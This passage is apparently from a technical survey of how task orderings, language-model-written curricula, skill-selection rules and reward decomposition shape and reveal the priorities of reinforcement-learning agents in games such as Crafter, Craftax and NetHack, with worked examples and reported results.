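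The models' interest ratings also followed difficulty much more closely than the participants' did. Difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in interest ratings for a typical participant, and at least 90% for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mishra and colleagues did not test tasks in games, but if the same is true of them, a ranking by "interest" could largely be a ranking by difficulty.

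A label can also depend on a wrong assumption about the learner. In another Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues added tasks that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these synonyms as boring. That would have been sensible for a human player, but this agent had no prior knowledge of language and had to learn each wording as a new task. With these labels it learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone. When Zhang and colleagues described this limitation in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled the synonyms as interesting, and the agent learned 393 tasks.

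More elaborate explanations have the same weakness. In a simulated kitchen, OMNI gave GPT-4 one list of tasks the agent did well and another of tasks it couldn't do, and GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before suggesting new tasks. In one example, the agent could bring an apple, a knife and a potato into view, but not bread or a plate. GPT-4 wrote that the agent seemed to have trouble recognising bread and plates. But the task required only that the object be visible, and objects were at different distances from the starting point, so the agent may not have gone to the right part of the kitchen. GPT-4 had only the two lists, so it could not have distinguished these possibilities.

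### What learning progress leaves out

OMNI's labels compare a task with what the agent can already do, but they don't include an estimate of how much one task would help with another. Pappalardo and colleagues studied this question in 2026, first working out when it is best to practise the task with the most learning progress.

Let $w(m)$ be the importance of task $m$ to the trainers, and let $\Delta_m(m')$ be the expected change in competence on task $m'$ after one unit of practice on $m$. In slightly simplified notation, the value of practising $m$ next is

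$$V(m) = w(m)\,\Delta_m(m) + \sum_{m' \neq m} w(m')\,\Delta_m(m') + F(m)$$

The first term is the improvement on the task itself, and the second is the immediate effect on all other tasks. $F(m)$ is the total improvement expected from later practice, weighted by importance, if the trainer makes the best choices from then on.

Ranking by learning progress takes only $\Delta_m(m)$ into account. Pappalardo and colleagues show that this is enough if three conditions hold:

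1. All tasks are equally important.
2. Practice on one task has no immediate effect on competence at the others.
3. Practice on one task doesn't change how much the agent can gain from later practice.

The weights then make no difference, the middle term is zero, and $F$ is the same for every task. The system also needs estimates of $\Delta_m(m)$ that rank the tasks correctly, and it can base them only on past progress.

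The second condition is unlikely to hold when all tasks share one network. In the 2021 Minecraft study, getting better at finding saplings also improved the agent's results on other surface items. The third condition fails in technology trees, because practice at collecting stone achieves little until the agent can make a wood pickaxe.

### Two graphs and a scoring formula

Measuring the missing terms would take a lot of extra training, so Pappalardo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, estimate them from written descriptions of the game, the tasks and the learner. The model produced two graphs before training began and made no further estimates.

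The *learning-connectivity graph* has an arrow from one task to another if learning the first should help with the second, either immediately or by making later practice more productive. It differs from the technology tree because, under the instructions, being a prerequisite is not enough for an arrow, and a harder task may help with an easier one.

Pappalardo and colleagues asked the model about every ordered pair of tasks five times, shuffling the lists each time. The weight $C$ of an arrow is the fraction of the five responses that included it, so a weight of 0.8 means that four of the five did. They do not interpret the resulting scores as the probability that a skill transfers.

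The *feasibility-evidence graph* is used to estimate when the agent is ready to practise a task that it can't yet do. For each task, the language model either labelled it as learnable from scratch or listed one to three tasks that the agent should be able to do first. The agent's average success rate on those tasks, again averaged over the five responses, gives a readiness estimate, $f(m)$, between 0 and 1. The system can therefore rank tasks on which the agent has made no past progress.

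The first graph feeds into a measure of how much a task could help with others, which Pappalardo and colleagues call downstream potential:

$$D(m) = \sum_{t \neq m} w(t)\,\max_{p}\Big[\,0.3^{|p|}\prod_{(s,u)\in p} C(s,u)\Big]$$

For each other task $t$, the system considers every path $p$ from $m$ to $t$ with at most two arrows. It multiplies the weights along the path, shrinks the result by a factor of 0.3 per arrow, and keeps the largest value. It ignores arrows leading to tasks that the agent already does at least 90% of the time. The score that sets the priority is then

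$$S(m) = \sqrt{|LP(m)|}\;\big[\tilde{w}(m) + \tilde{D}(m)\big]$$

where $LP$ is the recent learning progress, and the tildes mark quantities that the system has rescaled to make them comparable. Tasks with a success rate of 5% or less also get a second score, with $f(m)$ in place of the square root. The system allots 80% of practice by the first score and 10% by the second, and spreads the last 10% evenly.

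The three-task agent from the earlier sections shows the effect. Suppose that its trainers care only about diamonds, that the agent is making progress only on the stone pickaxe, and that both graphs contain an arrow from the pickaxe to the diamond.

| Task | Learning progress alone | With both graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Collect a diamond | 33.3% | 13.3% |

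With learning progress alone, every score is zero because the pickaxe has no importance of its own and the diamond has no progress, so the system samples evenly. With the graphs, the pickaxe ranks far ahead. In the previous section, the pickaxe got a similar share, 86.7%, under a rule that used only learning progress, with no target. An observer with only the two logs could not tell that the pickaxe now ranks first because a language model linked it to diamonds.

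### Results on single targets

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, ranging from standing next to a particular creature to killing eight monsters on one of the lowest floors. The agent received a reward of 1 for achieving its assigned goal and nothing for anything else. In the first experiments, one goal was the target and the other 255 were available only for practice.

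After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with both graphs reached the Dungeon, the floor below the surface, in 44% of attempts. They collected 64 wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods had similar final success rates, but the agents with the graphs learned faster. Agents that practised only the target succeeded at none of the four in the final test.

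These are averages of five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for the Dungeon. The Dungeon result also depended on the formula's settings. Allowing paths of only one arrow lowered it to 16%, and allowing three raised it to 54%. The researchers had dropped two other candidate targets after a trial in which no method ended with any success on them.

The comparison also puts learning progress at a disadvantage, since it had no basis for choosing among the other 255 goals when only the target mattered. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore reran learning progress with half of the importance spread over those goals. It then learned to defeat skeletons sooner, but still later than the full method. It did worse on the Dungeon and still failed on wood and the furnace.

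Most of the benefit came from the learning-connectivity graph. In the best run on the 64-wood target, the system first had the agent practice collecting smaller amounts many times, then moved on to the target once the agent could collect those amounts reliably. These intermediate goals are the kind of numerical variation that OMNI's prompt classes as boring. Whether a goal like "collect 32 wood" is a distraction or a useful step depends on what the trainers want.

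### A graph with shuffled labels

Pappalardo and colleagues tested how much the content of the learning-connectivity graph mattered by randomly shuffling its goal labels. The graph kept its shape and weights, but its arrows now connected arbitrary goals. Agents trained with the shuffled graph still got some of the benefit, so the method's success doesn't show that the original graph was correct.

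The feasibility-evidence graph was intact in this test, but it can't explain the furnace result, because no agent without a learning-connectivity graph had any success with the furnace by the end. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest that the method tolerates some inaccuracy. They also found that, in the successful runs, a real prerequisite still had high downstream potential in the shuffled graph. This was approaching the ladder for the Dungeon and getting a wood pickaxe for the furnace.

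So the agent can benefit from practising with a pickaxe even if the stated reason for the practice is nonsense. A person who inspected the shuffled graph after a successful run might conclude that its arrows described how the agent had learned, even though most of them would be meaningless. To check whether an arrow is correct, researchers would have to train an agent on the first task and measure the effect on the second.

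### Different orderings, nearly the same goals

In a second set of experiments, all 256 goals were equally important, and the agent could use only the game's basic actions, such as moving and crafting. The graphs helped modestly early on, but by the end the agent did about as well with learning progress alone. On average, about 94% of the goals achieved with each method were also achieved with the other. A list of the goals the final agent achieved would therefore be very weak evidence of which ordering had guided its training.

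However, the 94% overlap only reflects which goals the agent achieved, not how reliably or in what order. Average success over the 256 goals was only about 13% with the full method, so many goals may have been out of reach under either ordering. It would also help to know how much two runs of the same method overlap. If they also overlap by about 94%, the choice of ordering made no detectable difference to the final set of achieved goals.

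The ordering mattered more when Pappalardo and colleagues used a different learner, which could call its own behaviour for another goal as a subroutine lasting 32 steps. With the graphs, this agent had an average success rate of 31.3% and at least some success on 41.3% of goals, compared with 25.5% and 31.6% with learning progress alone. A plausible explanation is that an agent benefits more from learning a useful skill early if it can call on that skill directly.

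### SCALAR: correcting a graph from experience

The arrows in these graphs are loose claims that one task helps with another. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make more specific claims, which the agent's experience can contradict. The model reads the game's manual and describes each skill by what the agent needs beforehand, what it gains and what it uses up. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and certain amounts of wood, iron and coal. Since one skill provides what another requires, the descriptions form a dependency graph. A planner uses the graph to find a sequence of skills that leads to the target, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each skill.

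The first graph for collecting a diamond in Craftax-Classic was readable, but its resource requirements were too high. It listed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when the agent needed only 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron.

To correct such errors, SCALAR waits for the agent's first successes at a skill. It then gives the language model the original description and a record of those attempts, and asks for a revision. If the description changes, the system discards the partly trained policy and restarts training.

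The record has to cover the whole attempt. Suppose a tool takes three iron but the plan supplies only two. A few attempts may succeed anyway because the agent happens to find more iron nearby. Comparing only the start and end of these attempts would suggest that two iron are enough, whereas the full record shows the agent picking up a third.

With corrections, the agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, and without them in 67.3%. The best agent trained without a graph did so in 46.9%, so even the faulty graph was useful. It made the agent waste time on surplus materials but didn't stop it from reaching the diamond. But the success rate for eating a grown plant was about 91% with corrections and zero without them. The plant takes around 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime, which the manual doesn't mention.

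Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after the language model had described them. The table shows how often the agent collected a diamond:

| Changed recipe | No graph | Uncorrected graph | Corrected graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
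| Table needs 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

Using the graph with the outdated table recipe was much worse than using no graph, since an error of one piece of wood near the start of the plan affects every later step. A mistake about the iron sword did no harm, because the agent doesn't need a sword to get a diamond.

A plan based on what successful attempts required can leave out skills that are useful but not strictly necessary. In the full version of Craftax, SCALAR's main agent entered the Dungeon in 58.4% of episodes, while agents trained on all the game's rewards did so in 77% to 97%. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this gap to combat. An agent can reach the Dungeon without fighting, so SCALAR's graph correctly didn't list fighting as a requirement, and the plan left it out. The other agents learned to fight because the game rewarded it, and this helped them survive.

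### CODE-SHARP: rankings as programs

In *CODE-SHARP*, the ranking is a set of Python programs that run during training. A language model writes one program per skill, with a test for success and an ordered list of checks. Each check points to another skill that the agent should turn to if the check fails. The program for making a stone pickaxe works roughly like this:

1. If the agent has no wood, switch to mining wood.
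2. If it has no stone, switch to mining stone.
3. If there is no table nearby, switch to making a table.
4. Otherwise, make the pickaxe.

The system follows these pointers until it reaches a skill whose checks all pass. An agent with nothing in its inventory starts by mining wood. Once it has wood, the program sends it to mine stone, but the stone program's checks require a wood pickaxe, so the agent makes that first. The system repeats the checks at every step, and the policy receives only the name of the current skill.

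A person can read the order of skills within a single program, but there is no overall ranking of unrelated skills. The system starts from an even choice of targets among all skills, then favours those whose hard-to-meet requirements are already met. How often a skill is chosen as a target is a poor guide to how often the agent practises it. Because many programs call for mining wood, for example, the agent practises it far more often than you would expect from its share of targets.

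Harder skills earn larger rewards. The reward for each skill is roughly 1 divided by its success rate, up to a maximum of 10. For the three-task agent, the reward would be about 1 for wood, 2.5 for the stone pickaxe and 10 for the diamond. A single system can therefore give the most practice to one skill and the largest reward to another.

On Craftax-Classic, CODE-SHARP's agent had a median success rate of 94.8% over the 22 achievements, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM, an earlier method in which a language model suggests goals from a description of the agent's situation. The mean success rates are closer together, at 67.2%, 39.2% and 39.8%, because CODE-SHARP's agent did very well on most achievements and poorly on a few, such as collecting diamonds, which it did in only 16% of episodes.

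The first version of a program often had steps in the wrong order or lacked a prerequisite. In a longer run on the full game, which produced about 90 skills, the program for killing an orc warrior sent the agent down to the Dungeon before it had made a stone sword. CODE-SHARP has the language model propose variants of such programs and keeps those that raise the success rate. Across all the revised programs, the success rate rose from 24.3% to 41.0%.

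The system evaluates a variant without training the policy further, so the improvement at that point comes entirely from the program. This doesn't conflict with the 94% overlap that Pappalardo and colleagues found. They compared two orders of practice and then looked at what the agent had learned, while CODE-SHARP changes the order in which an agent uses skills it already has.

### When the agent learns something else

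The name of a CODE-SHARP program describes what it rewards, which may be only part of what the agent learns to do. In the dark mines of Craftax, one program rewards the agent for walking to the edge of a lit area and placing a torch there. Each torch extends the light and creates a new edge, so an agent that repeats the skill ends up exploring the mine, although exploration is not in the program's name or success test. CODE-SHARP used this effect by adding the skill as a prerequisite to other programs.

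An agent can also ignore the stated purpose of its practice. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write practice levels for Craftax, each with its own world, starting equipment and goal, and kept the usual game rewards. They explain that, without an added incentive, agents collected easy rewards, such as those for eating or gathering materials, and neglected the goal. A level designed to teach agents to make iron armour could therefore provide little more than ordinary play.

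A low success rate also misleads the language model that does the ranking, because it could mean that a level is too hard or that the agent isn't attempting it, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game.

Agents trained with the full system, in which a language model designs the levels, had an average return of 48.55 in new worlds, compared with 41.59 for ordinary training without a curriculum. When the language model had no information about the agent's performance or earlier levels, the return was 41.12, so its general knowledge of the game alone gave no advantage. When it had that information but could choose only each level's goal, and not the starting conditions or rules, the return was 42.82. A person would read the goal as the training priority, but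 choosing the goal alone accounted for little more than 1 of the 7 points gained.

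## Rules that select a skill at run time

The programs in CODE-SHARP guide practice and also determine which skill the agent uses next while it acts, so they serve as a selection rule. Of the five orderings, a selection rule is closest to what people usually mean by an agent's priorities, because it takes effect when the agent chooses a skill. It is often easy to read, since it may be a short program or a small diagram.

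### Agents with two levels

Agents with a selection rule usually have two levels. The upper level picks a skill, and the lower level, normally a neural network, carries it out one action at a time. For example, the upper level might pick "collect wood" once and then do nothing for 50 steps while the lower level controls the agent as it walks to a tree and chops it.

The use of such labels in Minecraft goes back to Shu, Xiong and Socher's *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Each of the agent's skills had a short verbal instruction. When the agent learned a new task, its upper part learned when to call an earlier skill by issuing that skill's instruction and when to act directly. A person could follow the agent's behaviour by reading the instructions.

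Researchers often describe a skill of this sort as an *option*, which has three parts:

- an initiation function, which determines whether the skill may start in the current state;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the skill is active;
- a termination function, which determines when the skill stops and the upper part chooses again.

The upper part of an agent, which selects the skill, can take different forms. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to issue subgoals in Crafter. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the selection rule as Python code for NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon of many levels. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to choose skills for simulated robot arms.

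| System | A skill may start when | It stops when |
|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | it is on the current menu, which depends mostly on its estimated chance of success | the agent achieves it or runs out of steps |
| MaestroMotif | its generated starting condition holds (only two of the five skills have one) | its generated stopping condition holds |
| SkillTree | the tree selects it | a fixed number of steps has passed |

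If the starting conditions allowed only one skill, a log showing that the agent used it is no evidence that that skill ranked above the others.

### A language model that issues subgoals

The upper part of HERAKLES is Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters that takes a description of the scene as input. The lower part is a network with about two million parameters that takes an image as input. Carta and colleagues removed hunger, thirst and enemies from Crafter and defined 17 goals, such as "go to tree" and "make stone pickaxe". These goals are both the agent's tasks and the subgoals that the upper part can issue.

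In one of the paper's prompts, the agent's task is to make a furnace, which takes four stones. The agent is facing a table and has wood, coal and a wood pickaxe, but it has no stone and there is none in view.

1. The system draws up a menu. For each of the 17 goals, a separate model estimates the chance that the lower network would succeed from here, and the system includes the goal with roughly that probability. It leaves out goals on which the lower network has had too little training or success. In this case the menu has four skills: go to tree, collect wood, place table and go to table.
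2. It adds the elementary actions, such as moving left or extracting stone, which are always available.
3. The language model assigns a probability to the text of each option, and the system picks one at random according to these probabilities.
4. If the choice is a skill, the lower network carries it out until it succeeds or reaches a step limit. (The paper gives this limit as 64 steps in one place and 128 in another.) An elementary action takes effect directly.

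Carta and colleagues don't report what the model chose here. None of the four skills provides stone, so a sensible choice would be a single move in search of some. An observer who expected "collect stone" would then see "move left" in the log and might conclude that the agent had the wrong priorities, even though "collect stone" was not on the menu. Even a skill that the lower network has mastered is sometimes missing, because a goal with an estimated success rate of 90% is left off about one menu in ten.

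The choices also change during training. When the task was to collect wood, the upper part at first relied on moves and on "go to tree", which it called about ten times per attempt. Carta and colleagues explain that it needed so many calls because the lower network hadn't mastered the skill. After about 25,000 upper-level steps, the upper part just called "collect wood". The method is designed to produce this change by also training the lower network on the full sequence of actions from successful attempts, which gradually turns a series of subgoals into one skill.

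The log therefore becomes less informative as the agent improves. Early on, it shows the steps the agent takes to get wood. Later, it may contain only the name of the agent's assigned task, with the order of the steps hidden inside the lower network.

The subgoals seem to help. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored 39.1 across the 17 goals, compared with 23.6 for a version in which the language model chose every elementary action. HERAKLES made a wood pickaxe, which it had practised, in 47% of attempts, and a wood sword, which it had never practised, in 40%. The other version made the pickaxe in 75% of attempts but never made the sword.

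### Python code that returns a skill

MaestroMotif has five skills. The Discoverer explores the current level of the dungeon, the Descender and Ascender find stairs down and up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. One network carries out all five skills, with an extra input that indicates which one is active.

People describe the skills and a general strategy in ordinary language, and a language model turns the strategy into code. The code used during training checks the following conditions in order:

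1. If the Merchant's starting condition holds, return the Merchant.
2. If the Worshipper's starting condition holds, return the Worshipper.
3. If the Discoverer was the last skill, return the Descender on the way down or the Ascender on the way up.
4. Otherwise, return the Discoverer.

Suppose the agent has just explored the second level on its way down, with no shop or altar nearby. The first two conditions fail and the third holds, so the code returns "descender". The network receives the corresponding index and chooses actions that lead to the stairs. On the third level, the code returns "discoverer". If a shopkeeper then comes into view, the Merchant's condition becomes true. The instructions for the stopping rules require any current skill to end then, so the code runs again and returns "merchant".

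The system needs only new selection code to perform a new task, with no further training of the skills. With code written to reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, the agent got there in 46% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for a language model that chose the individual actions itself.

The selection rule also affected which skills the agent learned, and in what order. Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, and most of the skills failed to reach high rewards. When the code switched between skills within an episode, the agent improved at the simpler ones first and used them to reach places where it could practise the others. For example, an agent can't practise trading until it can find a shop. The order was therefore partly a result of the selection rule, although nobody had written it down as a curriculum.

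### A decision tree over numbered skills

SkillTree starts from recordings of robot arms performing various tasks. It cuts the recordings into segments of equal length and trains a network to represent each segment by the closest of 8 or 16 learned codes. Each code becomes a skill, which has a number but no name. A second network, which becomes the lower part of the agent, learns to reproduce the movements for a given code and state.

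The upper part is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. In one kitchen task, the arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order. A decision by the smallest tree that Wen and colleagues show works like this:

1. The tree compares one measurement, such as the position of a joint or an object, with a threshold.
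2. The result determines the next comparison, and after at most three comparisons the tree arrives at a skill number.
3. The system looks up the code for that number.
4. The lower network uses the code to move the arm for a fixed number of steps, and then the tree chooses again.

This tree completed an average of 3.03 of the four subtasks. A larger one with 64 endpoints completed 3.25, about the same as the 3.08 of an agent whose upper part was a neural network. The skills also make the tree much simpler. When the researchers trained a tree to imitate a skill-based network agent without the numbered skills, it had 987 endpoints and completed only 2.11 subtasks.

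Wen and colleagues first train a "soft" tree, which weighs many measurements at each branch, and then fit a more readable, ordinary tree to its choices, sometimes using only the more successful episodes. On a second robot task, the soft tree completed 1.90 subtasks on average, while the ordinary tree fitted to its better episodes completed 3.00, so the two can't have been making the same decisions. If the ordinary tree controls the robot, it is the actual selection rule, but it would be a poor guide to the soft tree.

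### Strict rankings of objectives

A selection rule can also rank objectives, such as avoiding collisions and driving fast, and apply the ranking to every action. In a *lexicographic*, or strict, ranking, the agent uses a lower objective to choose only among actions that are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the higher ones.

Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return that the agent can expect on objective $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The first objective allows an action if

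$$\max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \varepsilon_1$$

Suppose that the tolerance is 0.5 and there are three possible actions:

| Action | Value for first objective | Gap from the best | Allowed? | Value for second objective | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| B | 9.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 4 | 13.8 |
| C | 6 | 4 | No | 9 | 15 |

The strict ranking selects B, because the first objective rules out C and B scores higher than A on the second. A plain sum selects C, because its large gain on the second objective outweighs its loss on the first. Doubling the weight of the first objective would make the sum select B as well (the totals for A, B and C become 21, 23.6 and 21). But if C scored 100 instead of 9 on the second objective, the weighted sum would select C, while the strict ranking would still select B.

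#### Enforcing the ranking when the agent acts

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, build this rule into the agent's value estimates. Let $c_i(s,a)$ be 1 if objective $i$ allows an action and 0 if it doesn't. For $n$ objectives, the combined value is

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

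The logarithm of 1 is 0, so an allowed action keeps its value for the lowest objective. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as its input approaches 0, which rules out any forbidden action, however high its value for that objective.

The agent then picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_{\succ})$, so it still varies its behaviour within the allowed set. In the example, it would pick B about 95% of the time, A about 5% and C never. Picking A therefore doesn't mean that the ranking has changed.

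The agent learns the objectives one at a time, in order of priority. It learns the first without restrictions and each later one using only the actions that the earlier ones allow. The system keeps a separate value estimate for each objective, so researchers can inspect which actions each one permits in a given state.

The effect of a given tolerance depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward for the first objective were multiplied by three, the gap between A and B would grow from 0.2 to 0.6. The gap would then exceed the tolerance and the agent would have to choose A, although the order of the objectives would be the same. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that the method can fail when the objectives' values have different scales, and that it relies on a computationally intensive search to estimate values when there is a continuous range of actions.

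#### Enforcing the ranking during training

LPPG-RL, which Qiu and colleagues published in November 2025, applies the ranking to changes in the policy. For each objective $i$, it computes a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a small change to the policy's adjustable numbers would improve that objective fastest. It then looks for the change $d$ that is closest to the lowest objective's gradient and doesn't worsen the higher objectives:

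$$\min_d \|d-g_n\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top}d \ge -\varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i$$

The default tolerance here is zero. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and the gradients of its first and second objectives are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$. Their sum, $(-1,1)$, would improve the second objective but worsen the first. LPPG-RL removes the conflicting part of $g_2$ and uses $(0,1)$, which still improves the second objective and leaves the first unchanged. The calculation assumes that each change has a linear effect, so it is reliable only for small changes.

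In this example, the first objective no longer improves, and with more conflicts training could come to a halt. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the system pick a number $N$ at random before each update and consider only the top $N$ objectives. When $N$ is 1, only the highest objective determines the update. They report that in a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, LPPG-RL did better than two earlier methods for strict rankings.

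The trained policy is an ordinary network that outputs actions. The ranking was in the training program, and the policy has no run-time rule to read. In Rietz and colleagues' method, the agent instead applies the ranking every time it acts.

### Orderings imposed by designers and orderings learned

In both methods for strict rankings, a person writes the order before training begins. A ranking such as "avoid collisions, then stay in lane" therefore shows what the agent's designers wanted, but whether the agent follows it depends on what it has learned. In the three-action example, if the agent wrongly estimated C's value for the first objective as 10 instead of 6, C would count as allowed. Its value of 9 on the second objective would then make it the agent's usual choice. The agent would regularly sacrifice the first objective for the second, even though the written ranking had not changed.

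MaestroMotif's selection code is also imposed. It reflects people's instructions and a language model's knowledge of NetHack, and reinforcement learning trains the skills without changing the code. The code accurately records the selection rule because the system runs it, but it isn't evidence of priorities that the agent developed through experience.

SkillTree's tree learned which skill to use in each state. But the task set the order of the kitchen subtasks, requiring the microwave before the kettle, much as Crafter's rules require wood before stone.

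In HERAKLES, reinforcement learning trains a language model to choose subgoals, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The prompt also lists requirements, such as four stones for a furnace. A sensible sequence of subgoals could therefore come from the model's earlier training on text, from the prompt or from experience in the game. Giving the original and the trained model the same prompts and menus would help to separate these sources, because any difference in their choices would be a result of the reinforcement learning.

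### What the names leave out

Readers rely on the names in a selection rule to understand it, but a name may not match what the lower network does. In HERAKLES, the meaning of a label can change during training. At first, "place table" may work only if the agent already has wood, so the upper part calls "collect wood" beforehand. As the lower network learns the whole sequence, "place table" comes to include finding a tree and chopping it. The same label could then refer to quite different behaviour in logs from early and late in training.

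In MaestroMotif, a skill's name describes what its designers asked for. A language model compares pairs of short game descriptions and judges which better fits the request. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions become the skill's reward. An error at either stage could produce a Merchant skill that does something other than trade but would still be named "merchant" in the selection code.

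Names in the selection code can also mislead. One composite task requires the agent to visit the Gnomish Mines, eat there once it gets hungry, and then travel to another part of the dungeon. After the agent arrives in the Mines, the generated code calls the Discoverer twice, and on the second call it sets a variable named `eaten_food` to true, whether or not the agent has eaten. A person skimming the code would reasonably assume that the agent leaves only after eating. The system also asks the language model for code that updates such variables from the game, which may correct the value.

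SkillTree avoids misleading names by numbering its skills, so someone has to find out what each number does. For each of the 16 skills, Wen and colleagues forced the agent to use only that skill throughout an episode and measured how often it completed each kitchen subtask. The skills differed in which subtasks they completed, and some were useful for more than one. These results are better evidence than a name because they come from the lower network's behaviour. However, they describe each skill from the usual starting position, and the same skill could have a different effect halfway through an episode. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the lower network itself remains unexplained.

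### Written order and frequency of use

A skill's position in a program doesn't show how often the agent uses it. MaestroMotif's code checks for the Merchant and the Worshipper first and the Discoverer last, yet the agent activated the Discoverer almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper. The Worshipper takes precedence whenever its starting condition holds, but that rarely happens because altars are uncommon.

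The code shows which skill is chosen when several could start, while the counts also depend on how often each skill could start. Someone who had only the counts would rank exploration far above altars. To recover the order in the code from a log, they would have to look at the moments when both skills were available.

A skill can also have a high call count because the agent performs it poorly. The lower network in HERAKLES needed ten calls to "go to tree" because it hadn't mastered the skill, and a better network would have needed fewer. Anyone using call counts to measure importance would therefore conclude that the skill became less important as the agent got better at it.

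### The agent that followed walls

In one case, reading a learned rule did reveal a serious problem. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) first presented the case, and Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents it again. The agent had a single level, with no separate skills. Its whole policy was a decision tree trained with SYMPOL, and each test in the tree checked whether a certain object was in one of the squares near the agent.

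The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent solved this task consistently, so its score did not reveal the problem, which was visible in the tree. The tree's rules kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. The tree had no rule for getting around lava and had not captured the task of reaching the goal. The agent reached the goal because following the wall happened to lead to the goal's corner.

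To confirm this, the researchers moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck. They then trained a new agent on randomised layouts, and it solved them. Its tree had rules for avoiding lava and walls and for recognising the goal and walking into it. The case study shows individual layouts but gives no success rates, so it doesn't establish how reliable the new agent was.

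Marton argues that SYMPOL is important because it trains a decision tree directly, so the tree people read is the policy the agent uses. The usual alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its choices, but the fitted tree can perform much worse than the network. In a pendulum swing-up task, where higher scores are better, a network scored −191 and a tree fitted to it scored −854. A tree trained with SYMPOL scored −323.

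This argument is weaker for the lava task, where copying the network did not lower the reward. The network scored 0.951, and the trees fitted to it scored 0.952 and 0.954. A fitted tree might also have revealed the wall-following, but the researchers would then have had to check that the network followed walls too. Moving the goal would have been a good check in either case.

Marton describes the case as goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. The reported behaviour fits this definition only loosely. The agent had learned a route that worked in one layout and got stuck when the layout changed, so it was not pursuing any goal very competently. The tree shows that the agent had not learned to seek the goal square, but it does not show that the agent was seeking something else.

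## Value estimates split by source of reward

A selection rule shows what an agent does in a given situation, but not which reward made that choice worthwhile. The agent's critic holds some of this information, but ordinarily outputs only a single estimate of the total reward. In *reward decomposition*, researchers train the critic to output a separate estimate for each source of reward.

### Learning the estimate in parts

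The technique requires a reward that is a sum of components. Crafter's reward qualifies, since it adds up 22 achievement rewards and a reward for changes in health. Let $w_i$ be the weight of component $i$, which is usually 1. As before, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, but here it counts only component $i$ and assumes that the agent then follows its current policy. The total is

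$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

This equation is exact, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain how to build it into most algorithms that train a policy with a critic:

1. Give the critic's network one output per component.
2. Train each output on its own component of the reward.
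3. Add up the weighted outputs whenever the algorithm needs the total to improve the policy.

All the parts then describe the same future, the one that follows from the agent's actual policy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an older design that trains each part as though the agent would later do whatever earns the most of that part's reward. At a fork with ore on the left and water on the right, the ore part would be based on a left turn and the water part on a right turn. The agent chooses its actions by the sum of these parts, so they still explain its choices, but they don't predict what it will collect.

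According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first split rewards to speed up learning and only later to explain agents. The paper shows the parts as a set of bars for each action. Some researchers still split rewards only for training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), for example, trains robots using a critic with one output per reward component.

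### Which part decides a choice

Suppose that an agent can mine or drink, and that its critic has one part for safety and one for ore:

| Action | Safety | Ore | Total | Total without ore | Total without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Drink | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

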